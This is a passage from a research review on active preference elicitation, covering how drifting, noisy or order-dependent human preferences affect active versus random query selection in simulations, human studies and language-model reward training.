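| Participant switches to new weights after | New answers as a share of all 50 | Best possible accuracy |
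|---|---|---|
| 10 queries | 80% | 92% |
| 20 queries | 60% | 81% |
| 30 queries | 40% | 69% |

If preferences switch late in a run, the final fitted weights fall between the old and new preferences, but closer to the old ones. Much of the remaining error would therefore persist under any selection rule that used the same fitting procedure. The simulations compare active and random selection when neither program allows for changing preferences, and the results could differ if both did.

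The researchers expect active selection to catch up, but only after more than 50 queries. That is little help to a developer who can ask only 50, and the usual reason for selecting questions actively is to ask fewer of them. However, participants in the kidney experiments judged 60 pairs in every session, so a change after 30 queries would come early in a study of several sessions.

How well these results apply to people also depends on whether the simulated changes are similar in size to real ones. In Boerstler and colleagues' experiment, models of the same person from different sessions predicted different choices for about 20% of pairs, partly because 60 answers were too few to fit the models precisely. The average change in preferences between sessions therefore probably reversed fewer than 20% of choices. This is close to the mildest change in the table, where active selection did well.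 Some people changed much more than average, and the simulations with larger changes may be more relevant to them.

Real participants also gave noisy answers, whereas the simulated participants whose preferences changed made no errors before or after the change. Keswani and colleagues leave combinations of problems to future work. They present their results as curves, and small gaps between the curves could be due to chance. If accuracy varied by 10 percentage points from one participant to the next, the gap between two methods would have a standard error of about 2 points. The evidence that active selection loses its advantage after a large, late change is therefore stronger than the evidence that it becomes worse than random selection.

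### Noise that comes and goes

Keswani and colleagues tested noise in separate simulations where the participants' underlying preferences stayed fixed. Under response noise, which adds a random error to the difference between the two scores, the Bayesian method outperformed random selection even at high noise levels. With an error of standard deviation 2, it took the lead after as few as 20 queries. The version-space method led at low noise levels but lost its advantage as noise increased.

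When preference noise made the weights vary from one query to the next, both active methods did about as well as random selection at almost every noise level. Active selection improved efficiency only when the noise was small relative to the weights.

Part of this contrast may come from the amount of noise, because the parameter σ is defined differently for the two kinds. For response noise, σ is the standard deviation of the error in the score difference. For preference noise with d features, each weight varies with a standard deviation of σ/√d, and the error in the score difference is the sum of these variations, each multiplied by its feature difference. If feature values are spread evenly from 1 to 10, that error has a standard deviation of about 4σ.

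With ten features, response noise of σ = 2 would therefore reverse about 8% of choices between random pairs, while preference noise of σ = 2 would reverse about 26%. A fairer test would set the two noise levels so that each reverses the same share of choices. The kind of noise may still matter, because preference noise is strongest on the pairs that active selection favours.

In the appendix, the standard deviation of the noise is divided by the square root of the number of queries, so a standard deviation of 10 on the first query would fall to 2 by the 25th. This could represent someone who is unsure at first and gradually becomes surer. Active selection did much better than random selection when the fading noise was response noise, but under preference noise it again did so only when the noise level was low.

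Early mistakes need not ruin active selection. Random errors don't consistently favour any particular weights, so later answers can outweigh them fairly easily. But when someone's preferences change during questioning, their early answers all support weights that are wrong for their later preferences.

### Participants who don't use a weighted sum

In a third set of simulations, the participants' preferences never changed but did not fit the model. Some participants followed if-then rules arranged in a shallow decision tree. With many features, the Bayesian method was only slightly more accurate than random selection after 30 queries. With few features, both active methods did about as well as random selection or worse.

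For other simulated participants, the value of one feature changed the weight of another. Both active methods could still beat random selection after 30 queries if there were few of these interactions relative to the number of features, but accuracy fell as the number of interactions grew.

The remaining participants used features that the program didn't have access to. Accuracy and the gap between active and random selection both fell as the number of hidden features rose. In the program's data, a hidden feature looks much like response noise. With weights and values drawn as in the study, one hidden feature would add an error with a standard deviation of about 2.3 to the score difference. This is slightly more than the response noise at which the Bayesian method needed 20 queries to take the lead.

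In Keswani and colleagues' study, active and random selection mostly tied when mismatches were large, whereas in Sloman and colleagues' study, active selection led to systematically worse predictions about simulated gamblers. The studies' different measures may explain some of this difference, because Keswani and colleagues' accuracy score penalises confident and hesitant mistakes equally.

More recent work tries to correct for the mismatch. In *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, Roy, Ren and Yu (2026) study how to find the best language model for each prompt by comparing two models' responses at a time. People's preferences may be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce. They therefore look for the scores whose predictions come closest to the true choice probabilities,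 and add a correction for the remaining error. Their active method needed fewer comparisons than uniform sampling to identify the best models. The true scores in their setup depend on the prompt but not on when the question is asked, so the method corrects for a wrong model of fixed preferences but not for drift.

### Changes that depend on the questions

Keswani and colleagues list sensitivity to query order as one way moral preferences may violate assumptions, but they did not simulate it. Their simulated participants' preferences drift, changing at a fixed point regardless of what the program has asked. A participant who has faced 20 close calls changes at the same moment and in the same way as one who has faced 20 easy pairs.

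The simulated people change their preferences at a fixed moment, but the timing for real people might depend on which questions they are asked. Active selection favours close calls, which take more effort, so it could push people to simplify sooner than random selection would. It would then cause some of the change it has to recover from. Hard questions might instead help people work out what they think, so that their preferences settle earlier. The simulation can't detect either effect, and it also omits the carry-over from one query to the next seen in the trolley experiments.

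Bıyık came closer to simulating order dependence in work on autonomous driving. The simulated user has several moods, each with its own reward function, and the car's behaviour in earlier trajectories affects which mood comes next. The program learns the reward functions and the rules for moving between moods together, using volume removal to choose its queries. In simulations it learned these changing preferences efficiently. However, its model already included moods that depend on earlier behaviour. The result is encouraging for developers who know what form the dependence takes, but it doesn't show how a standard program that assumes no dependence would perform.

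Questioning can also change people's answers by tiring them. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) simulates annotators who work for two days. Their fatigue depends only on how many items they have labelled, and rises each time they pass a threshold. Their mood also varies between the three periods of each day. The program uses mood and fatigue to choose which annotator to ask, so the simulation does not compare rules for choosing queries. To test whether active selection tires people faster, a simulation would need to make fatigue depend on question difficulty as well, with the size of that effect estimated from real annotators.

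In *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark in which language models help simulated users shop or book travel, some preferences emerge only when the model mentions something relevant. For example, a user who doesn't know that running shoes can have carbon-fibre plates can't ask for them until the model brings up a shoe that has them. Even the strongest of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time. These emergent preferences were among the hardest to satisfy, along with those that the user had to revise because nothing available met them.

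Another language model plays the user in these tests, following a script that lists the preferences in advance. The order of the conversation affects when the user reveals a preference but doesn't change the preferences themselves. This is milder than the order dependence in the trolley experiments. The benchmark also tests whole conversations, so it can't show whether active or random comparison queries would work better.

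### Gradual drift

Preferences may also change gradually, as they did in two simulations from 2026. In *PREFER* (2026), a program summarises reviews for a simulated reader whose interest moves steadily from one aspect of the reviews to another. The reader's weights at time t are

w(t) = (1 − ρ(t)) × old weights + ρ(t) × new weights

where ρ(t) rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 during the drift. One version of the program chose its evidence with some randomness, and the other used a deterministic rule. Both followed the change with a delay, but the random version shifted more of its estimate towards the new interest. The researchers suggest that randomness kept the program from locking in to its early choices, as the bisection program in the previous section did.

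In *PEARL* (2026), 75% of simulated users gradually reversed their preferences over the first three rounds of training, then kept the new ones until round ten. All the methods lost accuracy sharply during the change. A method that kept exploring during those three rounds finished 3.6 points ahead of a greedy one, which suggests that information gathered while preferences are changing can be useful once they settle.

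Neither result directly favours random comparison queries. Active selection may be closer to the exploring method than to the greedy one, because it picks the questions whose answers are most uncertain, not the option that currently looks best. However, it estimates that uncertainty from a model that may be out of date. Choosing some questions at random guards against this, though the reader in *PREFER* gave feedback on summaries and did not choose between pairs.

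*PEARL* leaves out drift that never stops, on the grounds that preferences settle after a transition. That pattern fits a person who has just discovered a new interest, but not the participants in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, where those who had changed sides once were much more likely to do so again. A simulation based on these participants would need preferences that move back and forth, so that old answers could become accurate again.

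Other papers model drift without active selection. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024), for instance, lets the scores in the Bradley-Terry model change over time, but takes its comparisons from an existing dataset.

### Benchmarks with fixed preferences

Most simulated people in this field are simpler than these. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns behaviour from rewards, researchers call them teachers. A widely used set comes from Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark in which simulated robots learn to walk or handle objects from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. Earlier work had mostly used a perfect teacher, who always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. Lee and colleagues kept that teacher and added five imperfect ones:

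| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Stochastic | Chooses with Bradley-Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the clips have similar rewards |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

All six simulated teachers have a fixed reward function and no memory of earlier queries, so question order doesn't affect their answers. The myopic teacher is sensitive only to the order of events within a clip. Each step counts for 10% less than the one after it, so an event 22 steps before the end has about a tenth of the weight of the last step.

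Lee and colleagues compared selection rules on a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. Rules based on the reward model's uncertainty led to better walking than uniform random sampling, while choosing queries only for variety brought no improvement. The uncertainty-based rules kept their advantage with the Equal teacher, even though it answered more of their queries with ties. This supports the theoretical case for asking about close pairs when preferences are fixed.

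Wrong answers did more damage than ties. The two learning algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested often did poorly with the Mistake and Stochastic teachers, although both teachers had stable preferences. Training the model to be less certain of each answer, a common remedy, did not help.

Researchers still use these teachers. *PB²* (2025) uses the Equal teacher to simulate human inconsistency, on the grounds that people become inconsistent when two behaviours are hard to tell apart. The studies of repeated questions support this. But the Equal teacher, as Lee and colleagues define it, declares a tie every time it sees the same close pair, so it doesn't reproduce the inconsistency of a person who may pick one option today and the other tomorrow.

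Many methods are tested only with simulated teachers. A review by Muslimani and Taylor, cited in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), looked at algorithms for learning from preferences published between 2012 and 2024. It found that fewer than half of the algorithms it covered had been tested on people other than their authors. Simulated feedback can still give results close to those from real people. In the 2026 paper, a method that learns from ratings did almost as well with ratings from eight real participants as with simulated ones, even though people often gave different ratings to behaviours with similar true rewards.

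*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used a perfect simulated teacher in its main experiments, but also trained reward models on comparisons labelled by crowdworkers. With these labels, no method did better with active selection than with random selection, and none predicted people's choices well. Drift or order dependence could have contributed, but so could disagreement between the crowdworkers, because the methods assume that all the answers come from one person.

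## Active questioning tried on people

Researchers don't know a real person's true weights, so they check a model's predictions against more answers from the same person. They usually collect these within minutes of the training answers, which can hide a temporary change in preferences. Suppose a participant in the kidney experiment normally has weights of 0.4 per dependent and 0.05 per working hour, but a run of questions about families raises the first weight to 0.6 for the rest of the session. If Patient A has two more dependents and Patient B can work 20 more hours a week, A scores 0.2 higher than B during the session but 0.2 lower on an ordinary day. A model that learns the weight of 0.6 will look accurate when tested on answers from the same session, but a week later it will predict A when the participant would choose B.

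### Hospital beds during the pandemic

The strongest evidence for active selection with real people comes from *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023). Its 193 participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They compared policies for giving critical care beds to COVID-19 patients, using figures such as the life-years each policy would save and the survival rate in each age group. The researchers had simulated 25 policies with British data, making 300 possible pairs.

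Each participant answered ten actively chosen queries and ten random ones. The active rule, called Robust, keeps every set of weights that fits the answers so far, with a margin for inconsistent answers. It then picks the query that leads to the best worst-case recommendation, assuming the person gives the least helpful answer and has the least favourable of the remaining weights. The researchers randomised which block of ten came first and put three unrelated puzzles between the blocks to reduce carry-over.

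The program then recommended one policy based on each set of answers, and participants chose between the two. Thirty-eight people either received identical policies or had no preference. Of the other 155, 94 preferred the policy based on active queries and 61 preferred the one based on random queries. Active queries thus showed a clear advantage with only ten questions, despite the noise in real answers.

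Randomising the order of the two sets also gives a weak test of whether preferences changed during the questionnaire. If they did, the second set of answers would be closer to people's views at the end, so the method that came second should do better in the final choice. Johnston and colleagues found no significant difference between the two orders (p = 0.43), with fewer than 100 people in each. Across all 193 participants, Robust's lead was 17 percentage points. By a rough calculation, that lead would have had to differ by about 35 points between the two groups for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting an order effect.

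The questionnaire took 6.5 minutes on average, which left little time for judgements to drift. Comparing the order of the two sets also can't detect carry-over from one query to the next within a set. The researchers did not deliberately repeat any pairs, but their data probably contain some repeats. If they drew the random queries evenly from the 300 pairs, about one participant in three would have seen a pair in both sets, giving roughly 60 repeats. These could show how often people changed their answers within a few minutes.

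### Moral judgements without a random comparison

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, used active selection to find which mathematical definition of fairness best matches ordinary people's judgements. They recruited 200 Mechanical Turk workers, half for a scenario about predicting crime and half for one about predicting skin cancer. Each test showed two algorithms' predictions for ten hypothetical people, along with the true outcomes. Participants picked the algorithm they thought was more discriminatory and explained why. A program chose the tests, at most 20 per participant, to distinguish between four definitions of fairness.

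One of the fairness definitions was demographic parity, which requires the same share of positive predictions in every group, whether or not the predictions are correct. The program matched 80% of participants with this definition in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario, each time with a likelihood above 80%. It calculated these likelihoods from the same answers it had used to choose the tests.

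In simulations, active selection identified a participant's definition after about 20 tests, while random selection needed at least 600. The researchers therefore used active selection for everyone, so they could not check whether random questions would have led to the same conclusion. They could have checked this by giving a group of a hundred people 20 random tests each. Twenty answers are too few to classify one person, but the group's 2,000 answers would probably have been enough to show which definition fit the group best.

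The program could not confidently match 14% of participants in the crime scenario and 24% in the cancer scenario to any definition. One of these participants gave explanations that moved between false negative rates and accuracy within groups. Srivastava and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, but the person may have been learning the task, reacting to the previous test or changing their mind. These possibilities can't be distinguished without repeated tests.

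The way participants explained their choices may also have affected the results. In a smaller trial, the researchers replaced the text box with menus that showed the disparity under each definition. The program then matched 17 of 20 people with demographic parity in the crime scenario and 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario. The researchers considered their findings robust to the change, but if they used the same threshold as before, the drop from 73% to 45% in the cancer scenario is larger than chance would usually produce.

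A 2022 poster seems at first to address changing preferences directly. Chen, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, studied what they call dynamic ethical preferences during a hypothetical epidemic. Thirty-three Mechanical Turk workers each answered 20 questions, which the program chose by mutual information. Each question compared two plans for distributing a cure in three phases among overlapping groups, such as the elderly, caregivers and essential workers. The model gives a plan credit for curing people in each group, up to a threshold:

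reward = sum over groups of weight × min(share cured, threshold)

Suppose a participant gives the elderly a weight of 3 with a threshold of 50%, and caregivers a weight of 2 with no threshold. Curing another 10% of the elderly adds 0.3 until half of them are cured, and nothing after that. Curing another 10% of caregivers always adds 0.2. The participant's priority therefore moves from the elderly to caregivers as the epidemic goes on, even though the weights and thresholds stay the same.

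Preferences in the model depend only on the situation described in the question, so the model includes neither drift nor order dependence. It corrects a form of misspecification, and a similar model could fit the participant in the kidney study who cares only about a patient's first two dependents.

The researchers had no random group. They checked the learned rewards against participants' written justifications for their choices and found good agreement. However, participants justified each choice immediately after making it, so a temporary shift in priorities would have affected both the choice and the justification. In a longer paper with the same title, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to establish statistical significance.

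### Surveys about real products

Market researchers have tested active questioning on larger samples, sometimes with real purchases. *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation* (Toubia, Simester and colleagues, 2003) reports a field test with 330 people on laptop bag features. According to *Application and Test of Web-based Adaptive Polyhedral Conjoint Analysis*, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a new active method, an older adaptive program or a fixed set of questions. Each participant then had $100 to spend on one of five bags and kept the change.

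Each person answered only one kind of question, which avoided carry-over between methods. But the baseline was a carefully designed fixed set rather than random questions, and the purchase came straight after the survey. The checks agreed well, and Toubia and colleagues considered their active methods promising enough to develop further. In simulations, the active methods did best or tied for best with few questions, but fixed designs did better in some settings with many questions.

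The bags later went on sale, and sales of their features matched the survey's predictions. This rare check on behaviour outside the session suggests that the average preferences in the survey were not just a product of the questioning, but it can't show whether individuals' preferences stayed the same. If half the buyers came to care more about a feature and half less, total sales might hardly change.

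Later field tests used other checks. In *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2003), 354 people chose among executive education programmes shown four at a time. According to the literature review by Johnston and colleagues, the study measured, among other things, how quickly each method reached its own final estimate. A method can do well on this measure by settling early on an outdated answer, as the error-free bisection program would.

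Johnston and colleagues also describe a study in which 2,255 wine consumers each answered questions from two competing methods. They based their own design on it because it compares methods within the same person. In a third study, 40 people listed all their preferences over 100 apartments, and the researchers compared these lists with the program's recommendations. A full list is a far more demanding test than a few extra questions, but only a second list made on another day would show whether the preferences had lasted.

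### Robots and the effort of answering

Robotics researchers have also compared active and random questions on people. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), 18 participants taught a robot how to serve a drink by comparing videos of its movements and using a slider to show how strongly they preferred one. Each person answered a set of ten random queries and a set of ten chosen by mutual information, with the order of the sets randomised. They also answered ten more random queries for testing. The model trained on active queries predicted the test answers better than the one trained on random queries (p < 0.001). Participants also tended to rate the behaviour it produced higher, though this result was borderline (p ≈ 0.05).

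Testing on random pairs was a good choice because it showed that active selection helped beyond the kinds of pairs the rule favoured. But all the answers came from one session. The researchers also had participants write down their preferences on each of five factors beforehand, to encourage consistent answers. This may be useful in practice, but it makes the study less informative about people who form their preferences as they answer.

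Bıyık and colleagues took a similar precaution by having participants rank the features first. Fifteen people then answered questions about simulated tasks, and 12 people answered questions about a physical robot. Each sequence mixed 15 questions chosen by volume removal with 15 chosen by mutual information. Participants found the mutual information questions easier. In both simulated tasks, they were also more likely to say they couldn't tell the options apart when the question came from volume removal.

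Mixing the two methods' questions prevented either method from getting all the answers people gave at the end, when they were tired, but it also meant that a question from one method could influence the answer to the next question from the other. The human study did not test random selection. In simulations, mutual information led to slightly fewer wrong answers than random selection, while volume removal led to more. Whether active selection makes questions harder therefore depends on the selection rule.

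More recent studies find that the right support can reduce the effort of answering. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people answer 80 active queries each, ten for every combination of two tasks and four conditions. In some conditions, the robot named the feature it was uncertain about and asked participants to focus on it. This made the queries easier, reduced the workload and helped the program recover the correct reward function. Changing the program's starting beliefs, and therefore the queries it chose, also improved accuracy but had no detectable effect on workload.

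Telling people which feature to focus on may also change their answers in unwanted ways. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, the robot's performance improved at first and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others. The trolley experiments raised a similar concern, though there the earlier case may have directed people's attention unintentionally.

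Merker and colleagues told participants which goals to apply, such as keeping a mug upright and away from a laptop. This gives a correct answer to compare the model with, but the experiment can't detect drift in participants' own preferences because they weren't asked to use them. *CRED* (2026) also gave participants goals to apply, with six queries per task. Participants found its actively designed queries easier and less mentally demanding, and the researchers limited the number of conditions to avoid fatigue.

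Active selection can also affect people through the timing and pattern of the questions. Several users in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) complained about waiting around 45 seconds for the system to calculate each query. Random queries don't need this calculation, so a study comparing active and random queries may confuse the effect of the questions with the effect of the wait. Johnston and colleagues avoided the wait by calculating the active queries in advance for all 29,523 possible sequences of up to nine answers.

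An online survey in *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) found that people can also infer what a robot has learned from the questions it asks. Someone who notices that the robot keeps asking about speed might conclude that it has misunderstood them and exaggerate their next answer, whereas random questions would not reveal what the robot has learned.

These findings about effort all come from participants' own ratings. The studies do not measure whether close questions make later answers slower or less consistent. Hauser and Toubia's estimate of the extra response error on close pairs is more direct evidence, but it covers only the answers to those pairs.

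### An experiment that could detect the problem

The longest series of questions is in Biyik and colleagues' work on batch selection, where ten people answered 150 active queries in each of two simulated tasks. The researchers judged success mainly by whether the resulting behaviour looked sensible, which it did after about 70 queries for driving and 100 for tossing an object into a basket. A series this long would be useful for studying fatigue or changing preferences, but the study had no random group.

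| Study | People | Queries per person | Compared on people with | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and colleagues | 193 | 10 active, 10 random | Random queries | Choice between two recommendations |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 200 | Up to 20 active | Nothing | Fit to the same answers |
| Chen and colleagues | 33 | 20 active | Nothing | Written justifications |
| *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* | 18 | 10 active, 10 random with the slider | Random queries | 10 more random queries |
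| Bıyık and colleagues | 15 and 12 | 30 active | Another active rule | Ratings of ease and of learned behaviour |
| Merker and colleagues | 12 | 80 active | Other starting beliefs, with or without explanations | Agreement with assigned goals |
| Biyik and colleagues | 10 | 300 active | Nothing | Whether the behaviour looked sensible |

None of these studies reports repeating a query on purpose or bringing people back on another day. The two studies that compared active with random queries gave both kinds to every participant.

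A better experiment could use the kidney pairs and two sessions a week apart. Researchers would randomly assign each person to active or random selection for 40 training queries. In the first session, everyone would also judge six fixed pairs, once early and once late, and finish with 40 random test pairs. A week later, they would judge the same six pairs and 40 new random test pairs. The program would learn only from the training queries.

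The main result would be the drop in each group's accuracy between the two sessions. Suppose accuracy falls from 85% to 77% with active selection and from 82% to 79% with random selection. Active selection would lead by three points on the first day but trail by two a week later, so researchers who ran only the first session would recommend the wrong method.

With 40 test pairs per session and accuracy of around 80%, one person's change in accuracy might typically vary by about 10 points. The experiment would then need about 65 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the five-point difference in this example, and about 180 per group for a three-point difference. The researchers would have to recruit more to allow for people who don't return. They should also check whether more people drop out of the active group, because the remaining participants might then differ between the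 groups.

To measure order dependence, the researchers could put a short run of similar pairs before each set of fixed pairs. Half of each group would first see a run focused on dependents and later one focused on working hours, and the other half would see them in the opposite order. Any systematic difference in answers to the same fixed pairs would come from the preceding questions. The halves should swap in the second session, so that each half sees both orders.

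This would measure carry-over in runs the researchers designed, which may differ from carry-over in a real active sequence. To test a real sequence, they could take the 40 queries chosen for someone in the active group and show them to new participants, half of whom would see the original order and half a shuffled one. If order doesn't matter, the fitted weights should be the same on average in both halves. Both orders would be fixed in advance, whereas an active sequence normally depends on the person's own answers.

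Another group could skip the training queries and answer only the fixed and test pairs in both sessions. Changes in their answers would give a better estimate of drift, because far fewer questions could influence them. If the other groups' answers changed more, the training queries would be the likely cause.

The fixed pairs near the end of the first session would also test whether active selection is more tiring. Both groups would answer the same pairs at the same point, so if the active group answered more slowly or less consistently, the earlier questions would be the cause. Both groups would need the same pause between queries for a fair comparison.

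## Active selection in reward models for language models

Developers who train language models on comparisons need tens of thousands of answers, far more than one person could give. Recent tests of active selection have often used another language model's answers instead of people's. A fixed model's answers don't change with fatigue or from one week to the next, so these tests show what active selection can gain without the effects of human instability.

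### Choosing pairs for a judge that never changes

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of choosing pairs of responses to about 60,000 prompts, which they processed in batches. For each prompt, 30 language models each wrote a response, and an ensemble of small neural networks predicted a score for every response. The average prediction served as the estimate and the spread as the uncertainty. A selection rule used these figures to pick two responses. A large language model acting as judge then rated both from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average won. The researchers added the results to the data and retrained the ensemble before the next batch.

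They then trained a new reward model on the pairs from each rule and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. They also fine-tuned a language model directly on the same pairs and tested it on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. The table shows the gains over the starting model, which scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2 and averaged 0.506 on the other tests.

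| Rule | Responses it picks | Reward model's gain | Fine-tuned model's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| DTS | The top response in each of two random draws of plausible scores | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| MaxMinLCB | The response with the best worst-case result, and its toughest rival | 0.230 | 0.016 |
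| DRTS | The top response in one random draw and the bottom one in another | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest gap that the uncertainty allows | 0.339 | 0.120 |

Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as real only if it is at least 0.02 on RewardBench 2 or 0.008 on the other tests. InfoMax, the rule closest to the uncertainty-based methods in earlier sections, beat random selection by 0.019 on RewardBench 2, just short of the threshold. DTS and MaxMinLCB, which look for the best response, did clearly worse than random selection. DRTS and DeltaUCB, which look for a large gap in quality, did clearly better. They also beat InfoMax by a wide margin in fine-tuning, but for reward models only DeltaUCB's lead over InfoMax exceeded the threshold.

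Rules designed to find the best response tend to compare two strong responses. The researchers think that the judge's choice then gives a noisier training signal than a choice between a good response and a poor one. This is compatible with the theory, in which close pairs are the most informative only when feature differences are equal. If only one feature's weight is unknown, a larger difference in that feature widens the gap between the two scores, and the information from the comparison rises until the gap reaches 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. A pair with a gap of 0.4 provides about an eleventh as much information. With 30 responses per prompt, a program can easily find pairs with large differences.

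A large gap between the two responses is not enough on its own. Another method always paired responses from a very small model and a much larger one in the same family, and assumed that the larger model's response was better. It had the best average gain in fine-tuning, 0.137, but produced the worst reward model, with a gain of 0.100. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the reward model's result to the lack of variety in the pairs.

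How many answers active selection saves also depends on what the answers are used for. Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match training on the full dataset, a saving of about a third.

The researchers in this experiment collected the judge's ratings of all the responses in advance, so each response had the same rating regardless of when a rule picked it, what the previous query was, or which response it was paired with. Drift, order dependence and position bias therefore could not occur.

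Rules that select pairs with large gaps might have further advantages with human annotators, although the experiment did not test this. Participants in the kidney studies gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on obvious pairs. Large-gap rules also test the model's confident predictions. Suppose a reward model has learned that annotators prefer long replies, and new guidelines then tell them to prefer short ones. A rule that selects only pairs with uncertain outcomes would avoid comparing a long reply with a short one, because the model already predicts the winner with confidence. A large-gap rule would select such pairs, and the answers would immediately contradict the model's predictions. However, it would collect few answers about difficult trade-offs, which are often the reason for asking people.

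### Choosing pairs while the model is learning

Active selection had less success in an experiment where the model in training wrote all the candidate responses. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, a response has a high implicit reward if training has made the model more likely to produce it. The paper tested an online version, in which the current model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge compares some of them, and the model learns from the results before writing more.

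Oh and colleagues tested an active rule that first kept the prompts where the model's responses were least predictable, then picked the pairs from these with the largest difference in implicit reward. They compared this rule with random selection for four models of up to 7 billion parameters, using judges that ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5. They measured the win rate (how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's) and average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

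Active selection did not consistently improve the win rate, and each cycle of asking and updating took about 20 times as long. It did make training more reliable when the researchers trained Gemma-2B, a small model, to be harmless. In that setting, random selection reduced average benchmark accuracy by 10 points with one judge and 12 with another, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the average changed by less than half a point, but the model's responses did not win more often.

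This rule selects for large gaps, as DRTS and DeltaUCB do, so the contrast with Melikidze and colleagues' results needs another explanation. A likely explanation is the source of the responses. Thirty models of different sizes and families produce both good and bad answers to the same prompt, while repeated samples from one model tend to be more alike. Oh and colleagues suggest that these samples already suit the model's training so well that it learns a lot from a random pair.

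The training algorithm may also matter. When Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two related algorithms, random pairs did much better than they had with DPO, but only with large datasets. Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit from other rules.

### Recorded answers and correct answers

Zhao and Jun report a clearer gain on human judgements. They tested their rule on a public Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful or harmless of two responses. The program learned a weighted sum of features from a frozen language model. It picked 50 pairs at a time, choosing those with the largest margin of error minus the size of one response's estimated lead over the other.

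Averaged over 50 runs, reward models trained with this rule predicted held-out choices better than those trained with random selection or four other rules. The researchers then used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and scored the picks with two larger reward models. The picks made with their rule again scored highest, though some differences were within the margin of error.

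Simply picking the pairs closest to a tie did very badly in simulations. The simulations used a set of 100 pairs in which the 40 close ones all involved much the same trade-off. The rule kept selecting pairs with that trade-off, which gave little information about the others, so it left the winner uncertain in more pairs than any other method did, including random selection.

People labelled the Anthropic dataset before the experiment. Each pair has one recorded answer, which the program receives whenever it selects that pair. Any effects of drift or question order in the original sessions are already in the data, and all the rules draw on the same answers. The experiment can show which recorded answers are most useful, but not how annotators would have answered if the program had chosen their questions.

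*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) studies mathematics and physics problems, where most pairs have an objectively better response. A model answers each problem eight times and treats its most frequent answer as preferred and its least frequent as rejected. In each of four rounds, GPT-5 checks 300 of these pairs with access to the correct answers. The model also trains on pairs it labelled itself and on new problems it wrote.

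After four rounds, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters solved many more problems than after training on randomly selected pairs. Xu and colleagues also ran their method without the self-labelled pairs and new problems, which shows roughly how much selection contributed:

| Percentage of problems solved | Random selection | Active selection only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34.57 | 36.38 | 43.58 |
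| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.07 | 11.95 | 14.46 |
| WebInstruct (physics) | 9.62 | 13.53 | 15.97 |

Selection accounts for about a fifth of the lead over random selection on GSM8K, none of it on MATH, and more than half on WebInstruct. The rest comes from the extra training data.

Xu and colleagues also tested an older active rule that combines the model's uncertainty about its responses with its uncertainty about which response is better. It beat random selection by 1 to 8 percentage points in five of six combinations of model and subject. The rule that Oh and colleagues tested comes from the same earlier work, although the two papers describe it differently. Active selection may therefore help more on problems with correct answers than on general helpfulness or harmlessness. But the main results have no error bars, and the smallest differences could be due to chance.

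One part of the COACT method checks confident predictions by selecting problems on which the model usually gives the same answer but which are unlike those it has solved correctly before. In the last round on GSM8K, GPT-5 rejected 83% of the model's labels for such problems. A rule that selected only uncertain cases would have missed these errors.

### Many annotators and weekly batches

Companies that collect answers from people usually get them in batches, whereas a researcher may question one participant at a time. Lambert (2026) describes a typical contract in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on using comparisons to train language models. The developer and a data vendor agree on detailed written instructions, and the vendor delivers answers in weekly batches for about six weeks. The early batches help both sides refine the task, and the developer often discards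 much of that data. The later batches should visibly improve the model.

This arrangement weakens the personal feedback loop described earlier. Suppose 50 annotators each judge 200 pairs a week, and a program chooses the second week's 10,000 pairs using a reward model trained on the first week's answers. Each annotator contributed 2% of those answers, so one annotator's unusual mood hardly affects the next selection, and most of the pairs chosen in response go to other people. In the earlier bisection example, by contrast, one person's outdated answers determined every later question that person was asked.

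Batches also slow the program's reaction to a change that affects all annotators. If their standards change on a Monday, they will spend the whole week judging pairs that the program chose using the old standards.

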